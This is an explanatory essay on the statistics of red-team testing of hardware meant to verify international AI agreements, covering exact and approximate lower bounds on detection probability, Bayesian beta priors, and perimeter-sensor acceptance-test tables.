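# Estimating Detection Probability from a Small Number of Red-Team Trials

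## What a staged evasion attempt measures

A red team is a group of people who try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses before an adversary exploits them. If states ever sign an agreement limiting artificial intelligence, they may first want a red team to attack their verification hardware, the devices meant to show an outside party whether AI chips are doing what their owner declared. The team stages a handful of evasions, and someone counts how many the device exposes. Using that count to estimate the probability that the device would expose a real evasion is a statistical problem, and it is harder than it looks with only five or ten attempts.

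### Why an agreement would lean on hardware

An agreement to restrain AI development requires each party to give something up, and a party that cheats while the others comply may gain an advantage. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the likely cheats are well-resourced states and look for ways one government could check on another without relying on goodwill. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, considers a case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance every AI training run above some quantity of computation. Finding a data centre is feasible because the building and its power supply are large. Telling from outside what its chips are computing is much harder, because the same cluster can serve a commercial product, permitted research or a military programme.

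*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that inspections take a lot of labour and don't give a continuous view. Inspectors who saw everything would also see trade secrets and perhaps state secrets. These problems explain the interest in devices that stay in the building and report only the fact being checked.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper led by RAND, describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The other three depend on hardware: security features in AI chips, network taps, and analog sensors that measure things such as power draw.

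The security features centre on secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. If the chip also holds a private key that its owner cannot read, it can sign certificates stating which code and data produced a given model, a process called attestation.

A network tap instead sits on the cables and intercepts traffic between AI chips and their users, or between servers. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) says that a tap must intercept all or nearly all of the traffic to be useful. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called the Secure Gateway Device. It sits between a data centre and the outside world and computes a hash of the data that passes, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The auditor keeps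 only the hashes, but can later demand the original data behind any of them and have a secure facility check that the two match, to find out whether the operator's account of its work is true. The device also rewrites packet headers and timing, where an operator could otherwise hide messages.

A tamper-evident enclosure is a box around a chip, a server or a whole rack that nobody should be able to open without leaving a trace. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes several ways to build one. Some are old, such as the seals and round-the-clock cameras that nuclear inspectors use. Others run a conductive mesh through the walls and measure its electrical resistance, which changes if a drill or a probe breaks the mesh. A tamper-responsive enclosure also reacts when it detects tampering. The one described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*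 (2025) wipes the private key that the chip needs to sign its claims. The other devices depend on the enclosure, because an operator who can open a tap and rewire it without being detected can make it report anything.

### How untested the devices are

Baker and colleagues write that many of these technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". They expect that a determined state could get around both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. They list even basic tasks as unsolved, such as designing and manufacturing suitable taps and tamper-proof server enclosures. Their evidence is a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and the paper has not been formally peer-reviewed, but other surveys reached similar conclusions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found limited evidence that tamper-proofing succeeds in practice, and Scher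 and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they covered needed years of research first.

Newer sources lead to much the same conclusion. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still describes mechanisms that "vary in maturity" and need further testing. AMD has announced chips with a sensor layer that monitors for physical attack, but according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, outsiders will not receive samples before the second half of 2027, so independent testing cannot start until then. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a plan by Lucid Computing, which builds such devices, cites a progress tracker that lists physical security as "not on track".

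Baker and colleagues propose starting with initial development and pilot programmes, then moving to world-class red teaming, and finally to manufacturing and adoption. The red teaming could be done, for example, through an international competition run by the US standards agency NIST, or by intelligence agencies. They justify this order on grounds of efficiency, since the organisations able to do the later steps have little time to spare. Judging by their cost figures, there may also be a financial reason. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip has left the factory, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A weakness that the red team misses could therefore be very expensive if it is found later.

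In this sequence, the red team's result is the last check before a prototype goes into mass production, and its readers will want a number.

### Attempts, catches and misses

A staged attempt, or trial, is one try at evading the hardware. It ends in a catch if the device or the person inspecting it reports the evasion, and in a miss if neither does. The detection probability p is the chance that an attempt of a stated kind, under stated conditions, ends in a catch. The miss probability is q = 1 − p. If the team repeated the same kind of attempt many thousands of times, p would be about the share that ended in a catch.

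The words "of a stated kind" matter because a catch rate is evidence only about the methods tested. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an enclosure that detects intrusion by measuring how radio waves behave inside it. The enclosure's developers had tested detection only with metallic probes, so the tests give no information on how often it would catch a glass or plastic one. AMD similarly limits the protection of its own product to specified methods of physical attack. The definition also includes the conditions of the attempt: how long the team had, what tools it brought, whether it practised on a spare unit, and how closely the inspectors looked afterwards.

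In a hypothetical exercise, a red team tries five times to secretly open a tamper-evident enclosure containing an AI server, and the inspectors catch all five attempts. In a variant, they catch four of the five.

Even in this example, the organisers should decide beforehand how to score an attempt in which the team gives up with the lid still shut and unmarked, since this is neither a catch nor a miss. The example assumes that no such attempt occurred. Counting catches also doesn't measure false alarms, which are reports of tampering when nobody has tampered, so a worthless seal that always looks broken would score five out of five.

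Another difference is that inspectors in the exercise presumably examine every enclosure the team has touched, whereas Baker and colleagues expect inspectors under an agreement to examine only a random sample. Suppose p is 0.7 for an opened enclosure that someone inspects, and inspectors examine one enclosure in ten. The chance of catching any single opening is then 0.07. But a state that wanted a large amount of hidden computation would have to open many enclosures. If it opened fifty, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.93^50, or about 97%, provided that a trick that works on one enclosure does not work on them all. The red team's estimate of p is therefore only one input to judging whether an agreement is safe to sign.

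### The binomial model

Suppose for a moment that p is known. The probability of five catches in a row is p × p × p × p × p, or p^5. For four catches and one miss, any particular order has probability p^4 × q, and the miss can fall on any of the five attempts, so the total is 5 × p^4 × q. In general, the probability of k catches in n attempts is

P(k catches) = C(n, k) × p^k × q^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts end in a catch. This is the binomial distribution. In an actual exercise the count is known and p is not, so statisticians turn the formula round: they hold k and n fixed and ask how the probability of the observed result changes as p varies. Read that way, the formula is the likelihood of p.

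The first of the estimate's three assumptions is that the team fixed the number of attempts in advance. Planning five attempts and running all five is a different procedure from stopping after the fifth because the results looked good.

The probability p must also be the same in every attempt. Suppose three of the five attempts are crude, with a 99% chance of being caught, and the other two are skilled, with a 50% chance. The inspectors would still catch all five in about 24% of such exercises (0.99^3 × 0.5^2), even though the skilled attempts, which are the ones that matter, evade detection half the time. The model would treat the result as five measurements of a single p, although the attempts have two different detection probabilities.

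The last assumption is that the attempts are independent, meaning the outcome of one does not change the odds for another. Five attempts by the same person with the same tool on the same afternoon may provide little more information than one.

In some AI verification cases, the assumptions hold by design. Cankaya and colleagues consider an operator who has misreported one record in a thousand and an auditor who challenges 3,200 records at random. The chance of hitting at least one false record is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^3200, or about 96%. Random selection makes the draws independent and gives each one the same odds. A red team instead chooses its attempts, usually ones its members know how to carry out, so somebody has to check whether the way they worked satisfies the three assumptions.

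### Why five out of five is not 100%

If all three assumptions hold, the obvious estimate of p is the observed rate, k/n. This is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of p that makes the observed results most probable. It is 100% in the example and 80% in the variant.

A detection rate of 100% would mean that q = 0 and no attempt of this kind would ever succeed, and five attempts are far too few to show that. The usual formula for the standard error, the square root of p × q / n, is also misleading here. With the estimate of 100% put in for p, it gives exactly zero, which implies that the estimate is certain even though the exercise has revealed little about misses.

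A more useful question is how devices of known quality would perform in the same exercise. The figures below follow from the binomial formula.

| True p | Five of five caught | Four of five caught | Three or fewer caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 16% | 81% |
| 0.70 | 17% | 36% | 47% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |

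A device that detects 70% of evasion attempts (p = 0.7) is unreliable, but it still catches five out of five about 17% of the time. When it does, its red-team record is identical to that of a device that misses one attempt in a hundred and also catches all five. A perfect result is evidence that a device is not very poor, since a device with p = 0.5 achieves one only 3% of the time. But it does little to distinguish p = 0.9 from p = 0.99, even though a device with p = 0.9 lets through ten times as many evasions.

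Part of the problem is that five attempts can only give an observed rate of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. A device with p = 0.9 cannot score 90%, and its most common score is 100%.

In the variant, the single miss proves that q is above zero if the scoring is right, and no run of catches can disprove that. But four catches out of five do not establish that p is 80%. Devices with p = 0.5 and p = 0.95 would produce the same result in 16% and 20% of exercises, respectively.

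Governments have to decide what value of p is good enough. According to the War on the Rocks article, in early 1963, during talks on banning nuclear tests, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. A red team cannot make that judgment, but it can tell the people who make it how much uncertainty there is. To do so, it has to state its result in the form "against attempts of this kind, p is at least such-and-such, with this much confidence", rather than "the enclosure caught everything". Each part of that statement can be wrong separately. The kind of attempt matters most when the adversary is free to choose, because, as Baker and colleagues observe, a state set on cheating will take the route where it is least likely to get caught.

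## Bounds when all or nearly all attempts are caught

To state that p is at least some value, an analyst finds the lowest p that could still plausibly have produced the record. For example, p = 0.5 is a poor explanation for the exercise in which inspectors caught all five attempts to open an enclosure, because a device with that p would produce a perfect record in only 3% of such exercises. A device with p = 0.6 would do so in 8% of them, which is unusual but plausible. Statisticians conventionally set the cutoff at 5%, so the bound is the value of p that gives a perfect record exactly 5% of the time.

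### The zero-miss bound

Each attempt ends in a catch with probability 1 − q, so n independent attempts all end in catches with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the zero-miss bound, the largest miss probability that a perfect record does not rule out:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 5, the fifth root of 0.05 is 0.549, so q could be as high as 45%. Five catches out of five therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that p is at least 55%. This is well below the 95% or 99% a government might hope for, but no other statistical method can raise the bound without lowering the confidence level. Suppose an analyst used a method that turned five out of five into "p is at least 60%". A device with p = 0.59 would get a perfect score in about 7% of exercises, and the analyst would be wrong each time, which is more than the 5% error rate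 a 95% method permits.

The 5% cut-off is a choice, and the bound depends on it. The same five catches support a p of at least 87% with 50% confidence, 63% with 90% confidence, and 40% with 99% confidence. A bound quoted without its confidence level is therefore incomplete, and a vendor could make a weak record look strong by choosing a low level and not mentioning it.

Software can cause confusion because many programs print a two-sided 95% interval by default, which leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one. When five out of five attempts are caught, the lower end of that interval is 48%. A one-sided bound suits this problem better, because the concern in relying on the enclosure is that it may catch a smaller share of attempts than the trials suggest.

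### The rule of three

There is a shortcut that needs no calculator. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the first equation gives

n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q. Substituting −q and rounding 2.996 up to 3 gives n × q ≈ 3. So if all n attempts were caught, q is at most about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

The rule became well known in medicine through a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that paper to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their endoscopic operations. By the rule, a surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can say with 95% confidence only that the death rate is no higher than 3%. The red team's record has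 the same structure because it is a short series in which the feared event, an undetected attempt, has not yet happened.

But this series is much shorter, and the approximation fails at that length. The table compares the two bounds when the inspectors catch every attempt.

| Attempts | q at most, exact | q at most, rule of three | p at least, exact | p at least, rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
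| 3 | 63.2% | 100.0% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 45.1% | 60.0% | 54.9% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% | 74.1% | 70.0% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% | 86.1% | 85.0% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

With three attempts, the rule gives an upper bound on q of 100%, which is uninformative, and with two it gives 150%, which is impossible. With five attempts, it understates the lower bound on the device's detection probability p, giving 40% where the exact answer is 55%. This happens because the rule uses q in place of −ln(1 − q), which is always larger, and much larger when q is far from zero. At q = 0.45, for example, −ln(1 − q) is about 0.6. The error shrinks roughly with the square of the number of attempts, so it is about one percentage point at 20 attempts and negligible at 59.

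The rule always errs towards caution, because both of its simplifications push the bound on q upwards. On a small exercise, it will make the hardware look worse than the exact bound would. But a red team with five or ten attempts has no reason to use it when the exact formula takes one line in a spreadsheet.

The rule of three is useful for planning large exercises because it shows that halving the bound on q takes twice as many attempts. To support a p of at least 99%, the inspectors would need to catch 299 attempts in a row by the exact formula, or 300 by the rule of three.

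### One or more misses

The same reasoning works when some attempts get through. The analyst again looks for the worst device that could plausibly have done this well, and "this well" now means k catches or more. The bound is the value of p at which

P(k or more catches in n attempts) = 0.05

The result is the Clopper-Pearson bound, also called the exact bound because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation to it. When k = n, it reduces to the zero-miss bound.

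In the variant of the exercise, the inspectors caught four of the five attempts. Doing at least that well means catching either exactly four or all five, so the probability is

5 × p^4 × (1 − p) + p^5 = 5p^4 − 4p^5

No simple formula gives the p that makes this expression equal 0.05, but trial and error finds it quickly. At p = 0.30 the expression is 0.031, so a device with that detection probability would rarely catch at least four attempts out of five. At p = 0.35 it is 0.054, slightly above 0.05. It equals 0.05 at p = 0.343. Four catches out of five therefore support a p of at least 34%, which means that about two in three evasion attempts could still succeed.

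For nine catches out of ten, the equation is 10p^9 − 9p^10 = 0.05, which gives p = 0.606, or 61%. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.05, k, n − k + 1) gives the bound for k catches out of n attempts. For four catches out of five, BETA.INV(0.05, 4, 2) returns 0.343.

Catching nine out of ten attempts is a lower observed rate than catching five out of five, but it supports a higher bound, 61% against 55%. A team that reported only the observed percentages would rank these two records in the wrong order. A single miss also lowers the bound much more in a short exercise than in a long one. It lowers the bound from 55% to 34% with five attempts, from 74% to 61% with ten, and from 86% to 78% with twenty.

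Scoring rules therefore matter a great deal in a short exercise. If the inspectors and the red team disagree about whether a faint scratch on the fifth enclosure counted as a catch, the lower bound differs by 21 percentage points depending on how they score it.

Similar shortcuts to the rule of three exist for one or two misses. With one miss, q is at most about 4.7/n, and with two, at most about 6.3/n. These shortcuts fail at small n for the same reason the rule of three does. For one miss in five attempts, the one-miss formula gives an upper bound on q of 95%.

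### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the procedure: if an analyst computes the exact lower bound after each of a great many five-attempt exercises, the tested device's p will be at least as high as the bound in at least 95% of them. This holds for any mix of good and bad devices, which helps when the parties to an agreement distrust each other, because they don't have to agree beforehand on how good the device is likely to be.

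The probability that this particular enclosure has a p above 55% need not be 95%, because it also depends on how common poor designs are. Suppose that red teams test 100 designs with five attempts each and that, unknown to anyone, 90 of the designs are poor (p = 0.5) and 10 are good (p = 0.95). About three of the poor designs and about eight of the good ones will catch all five attempts. An analyst who concludes that p is at least 55% for all eleven will be wrong about three of them, or 27%.

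The procedure still meets its stated confidence level. The analyst announced 100 lower bounds, and those for the other 89 designs were all true, so only about 3% of the total were false. But the false bounds all belong to designs with perfect scores, which are the ones governments would act on. If all 100 designs had been good, none of the bounds would have been false. The probability that a given device's detection probability exceeds its bound therefore depends on what kinds of device were likely to be tested, and the confidence calculation does not use that information. A Bayesian bound does, but it requires the analyst to state that information as a prior.

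The eleven designs also show how selection can invalidate a confidence statement. If a ministry hears only about the devices with perfect records, far more than 5% of the confidence statements it hears will be wrong, even though each was calculated correctly.

The actual confidence of the exact bound is usually higher than the stated 95%. Five attempts have six possible results, so the analyst can report only six bounds: 0, 1, 8, 19, 34 and 55%. If a device has p = 0.9, all six are below its true detection probability, so the reported bound is always correct and the actual confidence is 100%. If p = 0.5, only a perfect score produces a false bound. This happens 3% of the time, so the actual confidence is 97%. The error rate reaches 5% only if p is just below one of the bounds, for instance at 0.549.

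Statisticians call such a method conservative. It exceeds its stated confidence level because the number of catches is always a whole number, and the method has to reach that level even for the least favorable value of p. Exercises with more attempts have more possible catch rates, spaced closer together, so the method exceeds the stated level by less.

### Error bars that vanish

Most published error bars come from a different method, which relies on the central limit theorem: the average of many independent outcomes approximately follows a normal distribution. The textbook one-sided 95% lower bound is the observed catch rate minus 1.645 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that same rate.

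When every attempt is caught, the estimated standard error is zero, so the formula subtracts nothing from the observed rate and gives a lower bound of 100%, whether the team made five attempts or five hundred. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, a 1997 paper on clinical studies, warned that the usual approximate methods cannot be applied when no patients have adverse events, and added that researchers often report no interval in such cases.

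With p = 0.9 and five attempts, the device catches every attempt in 59% of exercises, and each time an analyst using the recipe would wrongly conclude that it catches everything. A nominally 95% reliable procedure would therefore be wrong more often than right. The recipe can also give impossible values when there are misses. For four catches out of five, the two-sided interval runs from 45% to 115%.

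More attempts help less than one might expect. A device with p = 0.99 gets through 100 attempts without a miss 37% of the time, and the recipe then returns a bound of 100% again. The recipe's reliability depends on the number of misses, and a good detector produces very few. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, concluded that the common textbook rules for when the approximation is safe are misleading and "cannot be trusted".

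Some AI researchers have made the same mistake. Evaluations of language models often mark each answer right or wrong, so a model's accuracy is a proportion, like a catch rate. Researchers who report error bars typically compute them from the central limit theorem (CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but found that it usually underestimates the uncertainty dramatically for smaller, specialised ones. They recommend other frequentist and Bayesian methods and provide a software library for them. The paper's full title limits the warning to evaluations with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", and an exercise with five or ten staged evasions is far below that threshold.

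The Wilson interval is a popular fix. It still uses the normal curve, but it calculates a standard error for each candidate value of p, whereas the textbook recipe calculates it once, from the observed rate. Wilson's method keeps a candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.645 of that candidate's standard errors. Even if the inspectors caught everything, a candidate of p = 0.7 has a standard error well above zero, so the interval doesn't collapse to a single point. For a perfect record, the lower bound simplifies to n / (n + 2.71), which is 65% for five attempts.

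The next table gives the one-sided 95% lower bound on p by each method.

| Catches | Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | Wilson | Textbook recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% | 65% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 44% | 51% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 79% | 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% | 91% | 100% |

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method with a standard prior. Their argument is good for ordinary scientific work. The exact interval is wider than necessary for most values of p, and a researcher who reports many proportions may reasonably prefer a method whose error rate averages about 5% to one whose error rate never exceeds 5%.

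In treaty verification, the only dangerous error is overestimating the detection probability. A device with p = 0.64 catches all five attempts in about 11% of exercises, and each time the Wilson lower bound of 65% is too high, which is twice the advertised error rate. A two-sided interval can offset excess errors at the lower end with a conservative upper end, but that doesn't help a party worried about cheating. With five or ten attempts, the exact bound is safer because its error rate stays within the advertised rate for every p, although the bound is about ten percentage points lower after five catches in five attempts. By 29 attempts, the two bounds differ by only about one point.

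### Perimeter sensors

Engineers who install intrusion alarms already use this arithmetic. *Electronic Security System Acceptance Testing* (2023), a US Army Corps of Engineers template for military contracts, covers fence sensors, motion detectors and similar equipment. A "test intruder" of specified height and weight walks, runs, crawls, jumps or climbs through the sensor's field, and the testers count the alarms. Contracts or regulations set the detection probability and confidence level for each zone, and a table lists how many attempts the testers need.

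| Misses allowed | p ≥ 90%, 90% confidence | p ≥ 90%, 95% confidence | p ≥ 95%, 90% confidence | p ≥ 95%, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 29 | 45 | 59 |
| 1 | 38 | 46 | 77 | 93 |
| 2 | 52 | 61 | 105 | 124 |
| 3 | 65 | 76 | 132 | 153 |
| 4 | 78 | 89 | 158 | 181 |
| 5 | 91 | 103 | 184 | 208 |

The 29 and 59 in the first row come from solving the zero-miss bound for the number of attempts. They are the fewest attempts, all caught, that support 90% and 95% detection at 95% confidence. The rest of the 90%-detection, 95%-confidence column comes from the Clopper-Pearson calculation. For one miss, the entry is 46 because a sensor with p = 0.9 would miss at most one of 46 attempts 4.8% of the time, just under the 5% limit. With 45 attempts, the probability would be 5.2%.

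Allowing one miss therefore requires 17 more attempts at the 90% standard and 34 more at the 95% standard. The extra attempts may be worthwhile, since a sensor with p = 0.95, comfortably above the 90% standard, would miss at least once in 29 attempts about three times in four. But the testers have to choose the row before they start. If they plan for 29 attempts, see a miss and continue to 46, the sensor has had two chances to pass and the confidence level is no longer 95%.

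USACE requires this testing only where someone needs to validate a detection requirement, and for exterior sensors it accepts that correct installation may be enough. A person can crawl past a fence 29 times in a day or two, but a single serious attempt to open a tamper-evident enclosure may take specialists weeks and destroy the enclosure.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear sites, gives similar advice in its guide *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997). The guide sets a design goal of 90% detection with 95% confidence, and describes an acceptable test in which the system detects 30 intrusions out of 30 in each segment of the perimeter. Thirty is one more than the minimum needed to meet that goal, and gives a confidence of nearly 96%.

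The guide is looser once a miss occurs, and a site can follow it exactly yet fall short of the guide's stated goal. If the check that follows a miss finds nothing wrong with the system, the testers may make ten more attempts and accept 39 detections out of 40. The accompanying table also lists 48 out of 50. A sensor with p = 0.9 would do at least this well about 8% and 11% of the time, respectively, so these results would support the 90% claim with only 92% and 89% confidence, even if the testers had planned on 40 or 50 attempts from the beginning. In an alternative scheme, testers make one attempt a week for a year and need 50 detections in the 52 weeks, which gives 90% confidence.

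In a 2020 review, NRC staff called the guide "technically out of date" and decided to revise it, mainly because of newer sensor technology and changed regulations. The resulting draft, *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), keeps both the 90% and 95% goal and the table of 30, 40 and 50 attempts, so the mismatch would remain. The draft is not final, and the NRC's list of guides, last updated on 8 September 2026, still shows the October 1997 version as the latest.

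In the NRC's test, testers are to attack the most vulnerable part of each segment with a combination of all the applicable approaches, and the guide gives six examples: walking, running, jumping, crawling, rolling and climbing. Detecting every attempt supports the 90% figure for the average p across the approaches used, even if p differs between them, because for any given average, a perfect record is most likely when every approach has the same p. But it supports a much lower figure for each approach separately. If the testers divided the 30 attempts equally among all six, they would crawl past the sensor only five times, and five detections out of five support a p of at least 55% against crawling.

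## Updating a prior with catches and misses

Five catches out of five support a p of at least 55%, but that bound doesn't give the probability that this particular device is a good one. That probability depends partly on what the analyst had reason to believe before the exercise. Bayesian statistics expresses that belief as a prior, a probability distribution for p, and combines it with the record to get a posterior, the distribution for p after the exercise.

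In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Thomas Bayes asked for the chance that an unknown probability lies between any two chosen values, given how often the event has happened and how often it has failed to happen. A friend sent the essay to the Royal Society in 1763, after Bayes's death. A red team estimating detection probability faces the same problem, where the event is a catch.

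### Why the beta distribution is convenient

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density at each value of p by the probability of the observed record at that value. For k catches in n attempts,

posterior density ∝ prior density × p^k × q^(n − k)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The analyst rescales the curve so that the area under it is 1. The factor C(n, k) from the binomial formula is the same for every p, so it cancels in the rescaling.

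The simplest prior is uniform, with every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its density is 1 everywhere, so after five catches the posterior is proportional to p^5. The area under p^5 is 1/6, so the posterior density is 6p^5. This density is 0.19 at p = 0.5 and 3.5 at p = 0.9, so a value near 0.9 is now about 19 times as likely as one near 0.5.

The beta distribution makes this calculation possible for many other priors. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to p^(a − 1) × q^(b − 1). Multiplying that by p^k × q^(n − k) only adds to the exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution:

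Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + catches, b + misses)

The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Five catches update it to Beta(6, 1), and four catches and a miss update it to Beta(5, 2). Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, interprets the parameters of a Beta(a, b) prior as a extra successes and b extra failures added to the data, so a uniform prior counts as two earlier attempts, one caught and one missed. The mean of a beta distribution is a/(a + b), which is 6/7 (0.857) after five catches and 5/7 (0.714) after four catches and a miss. Both estimates are below the observed rates of 100% and 80% because the prior adds an imaginary miss.

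The order of the results does not affect the posterior, and the posterior from one exercise can serve as the prior for the next. If the same team made five more attempts of the same kind on the same device, and the inspectors caught them all, Beta(6, 1) would become Beta(11, 1), as if the team had made all ten attempts in one exercise.

According to Richard Price, the friend who submitted Bayes's essay, Bayes first assumed a uniform prior, in which p is equally likely to fall in any two ranges of equal width, but then worried that not everyone would find this reasonable. Two governments negotiating over a device may not accept this assumption either, and with only five attempts the choice of prior strongly affects the estimate. This section uses the uniform prior to show how the method works.

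### Reading the posterior

Since the density after five catches is 6p^5, the probability that p is below x is x^6. Setting x^6 = 0.05 gives x = 0.607. Given the prior and the record, there is a 95% probability that p is above this value, which is called the 95% lower credible bound. After four catches and a miss, the bound is 0.418.

A government that requires a device to catch at least 90% of attempts may care more about the probability that p exceeds 0.9 than about a bound on p. After five catches, that probability is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%, up from 10% before the exercise. The table gives the same calculation for other standards.

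| Standard | Before the exercise | After five of five | After four of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| p above 0.50 | 50% | 98% | 89% |
| p above 0.80 | 20% | 74% | 34% |
| p above 0.90 | 10% | 47% | 11% |
| p above 0.95 | 5% | 26% | 3% |
| p above 0.99 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% |

Five catches in five trials are strong evidence that p exceeds 0.5, but the probability that the device meets a 90% standard is still slightly below one half. With four catches and one miss, that probability is 11%, almost the same as before the trials, because the catches make low values of p less likely while the miss does the same for values near 1. An analyst with this prior would need 28 catches in a row to be 95% sure that p exceeds 0.9, since the probability after n straight catches is 1 − 0.9^(n+1), which first passes 95% at n = 28.

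In a spreadsheet, 1 − BETA.DIST(0.9, 6, 1, TRUE) gives the 47%, and BETA.INV(0.05, 6, 1) gives the credible bound of 0.607.

As with confidence intervals, the software's default may not be the interval you need. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the uniform-prior posterior for small AI evaluations, and their sample code leaves 2.5% of the probability outside each end of the interval. For five catches out of five, that interval runs from 54% to 99.6%, which excludes p = 1, where the posterior density is highest. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) covers the opposite case, in which an event never occurs in n trials, and shows that an interval made up of the most probable values starts at zero. For five catches out of five, the equivalent interval runs from 61% to 100%, so its lower end is the one-sided bound.

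### Credible bounds and confidence bounds

After five catches, the credible bound is 61% and the exact confidence bound is 55%. Both are labeled 95%, and Bowyer and colleagues warn that people commonly misread a confidence interval as a credible interval. A credible bound gives a probability for p itself, while a confidence level describes the procedure, and the probability for p is only as reliable as the prior.

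In the earlier example of 100 designs, an analyst who knew the mix of good and poor designs could use it as the prior, and would give any design with a perfect record a 73% chance of being good. But if the prior is wrong, the credible bound can fail more often than its stated error rate. A device with p = 0.6 catches five out of five in about 8% of exercises, and the credible bound of 0.607 is then too high. The exact bound stays within its stated error rate. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of AI agents, proves this for every p and any number of trials.

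Credible intervals meet their stated level only on average. Hofer and Held (2022) point out in *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* that this average is exactly right if the true values are distributed as the prior assumes. In one of their main experiments, Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with as few as three questions and found that uniform-prior intervals performed well, but they had drawn the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution, which guarantees a correct average. They also varied that distribution in an appendix, but simulated accuracies cannot establish what share of real enclosures are poor.

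### The prior hidden in the exact bound

The exact lower bound is also a Bayesian bound with a Beta(0, 1) prior. After five catches, the prior becomes Beta(5, 1). The probability that p is below x is then x^5. Setting x^5 = 0.05 gives x = 0.549, the same 55% bound as before.

To see why this works for any record, imagine a computer that simulates each attempt by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and counting a catch if the number is below p. Each attempt then has probability p of ending in a catch. A run of n attempts contains k or more catches exactly when the k-th smallest of the n numbers is below p. The k-th smallest of n such numbers follows the distribution Beta(k, n − k + 1), so

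P(k or more catches in n attempts) = P(a draw from Beta(k, n − k + 1) is below p)

The exact bound is the p that makes the left side 0.05. An analyst who starts with Beta(0, 1) and sees k catches and n − k misses has the posterior Beta(k, n − k + 1), and its 5th percentile is the p that makes the right side 0.05. The two sides are equal, so both methods give the same p. This is also why BETA.INV(0.05, 4, 2) returned the exact bound for four catches out of five.

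Beta(0, 1) counts as one earlier miss and no earlier catches. Its density is proportional to 1/p, which rises so steeply near zero that the area under it is infinite. The prior is therefore improper, and it becomes a usable distribution only after the first catch. It is an odd description of anyone's beliefs, since it implies that the device is almost certainly worthless until it catches something, but this pessimism is why the exact bound is cautious.

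Thulin describes the exact bound as the uniform-prior bound with the prior information removed, and writes that this means removing one success and one failure from the record. His formula removes only the success. The exact bound for five catches out of five therefore equals the uniform-prior bound for four out of four, which still includes the prior's imaginary miss.

The match holds only for the lower bound. Hofer and Held show that the upper end of the exact interval corresponds to a different prior, Beta(1, 0), which counts as one earlier catch. The two ends of a two-sided exact interval therefore correspond to a pessimistic prior and an optimistic one, and no single beta prior produces both.

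### The next attempt

An operator thinking of opening an enclosure cares about what will happen on the next attempt. If p were known, the chance of a catch would simply be p. Since it is unknown, the analyst averages p over the posterior, which gives the posterior mean. With a uniform prior and k catches in n attempts,

P(next attempt ends in a catch) = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace stated the rule of succession in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 translation) for an event that has happened every time so far. After five catches out of five, the rule gives an estimated detection probability of 6/7, or 86%.

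A version of Bayes's own thought experiment explains the 6/7 without calculus. Someone throws a ball at random onto a level table, and p is the fraction of the table to the left of where it stops. They then throw one more ball for each attempt, which counts as a catch if it stops to the left of the first ball. After five catches, the first ball is the rightmost of six. A seventh ball is equally likely to take any of the seven places in the left-to-right order, and only one of them is to the right of the first ball, so the chance of a catch is 6/7.

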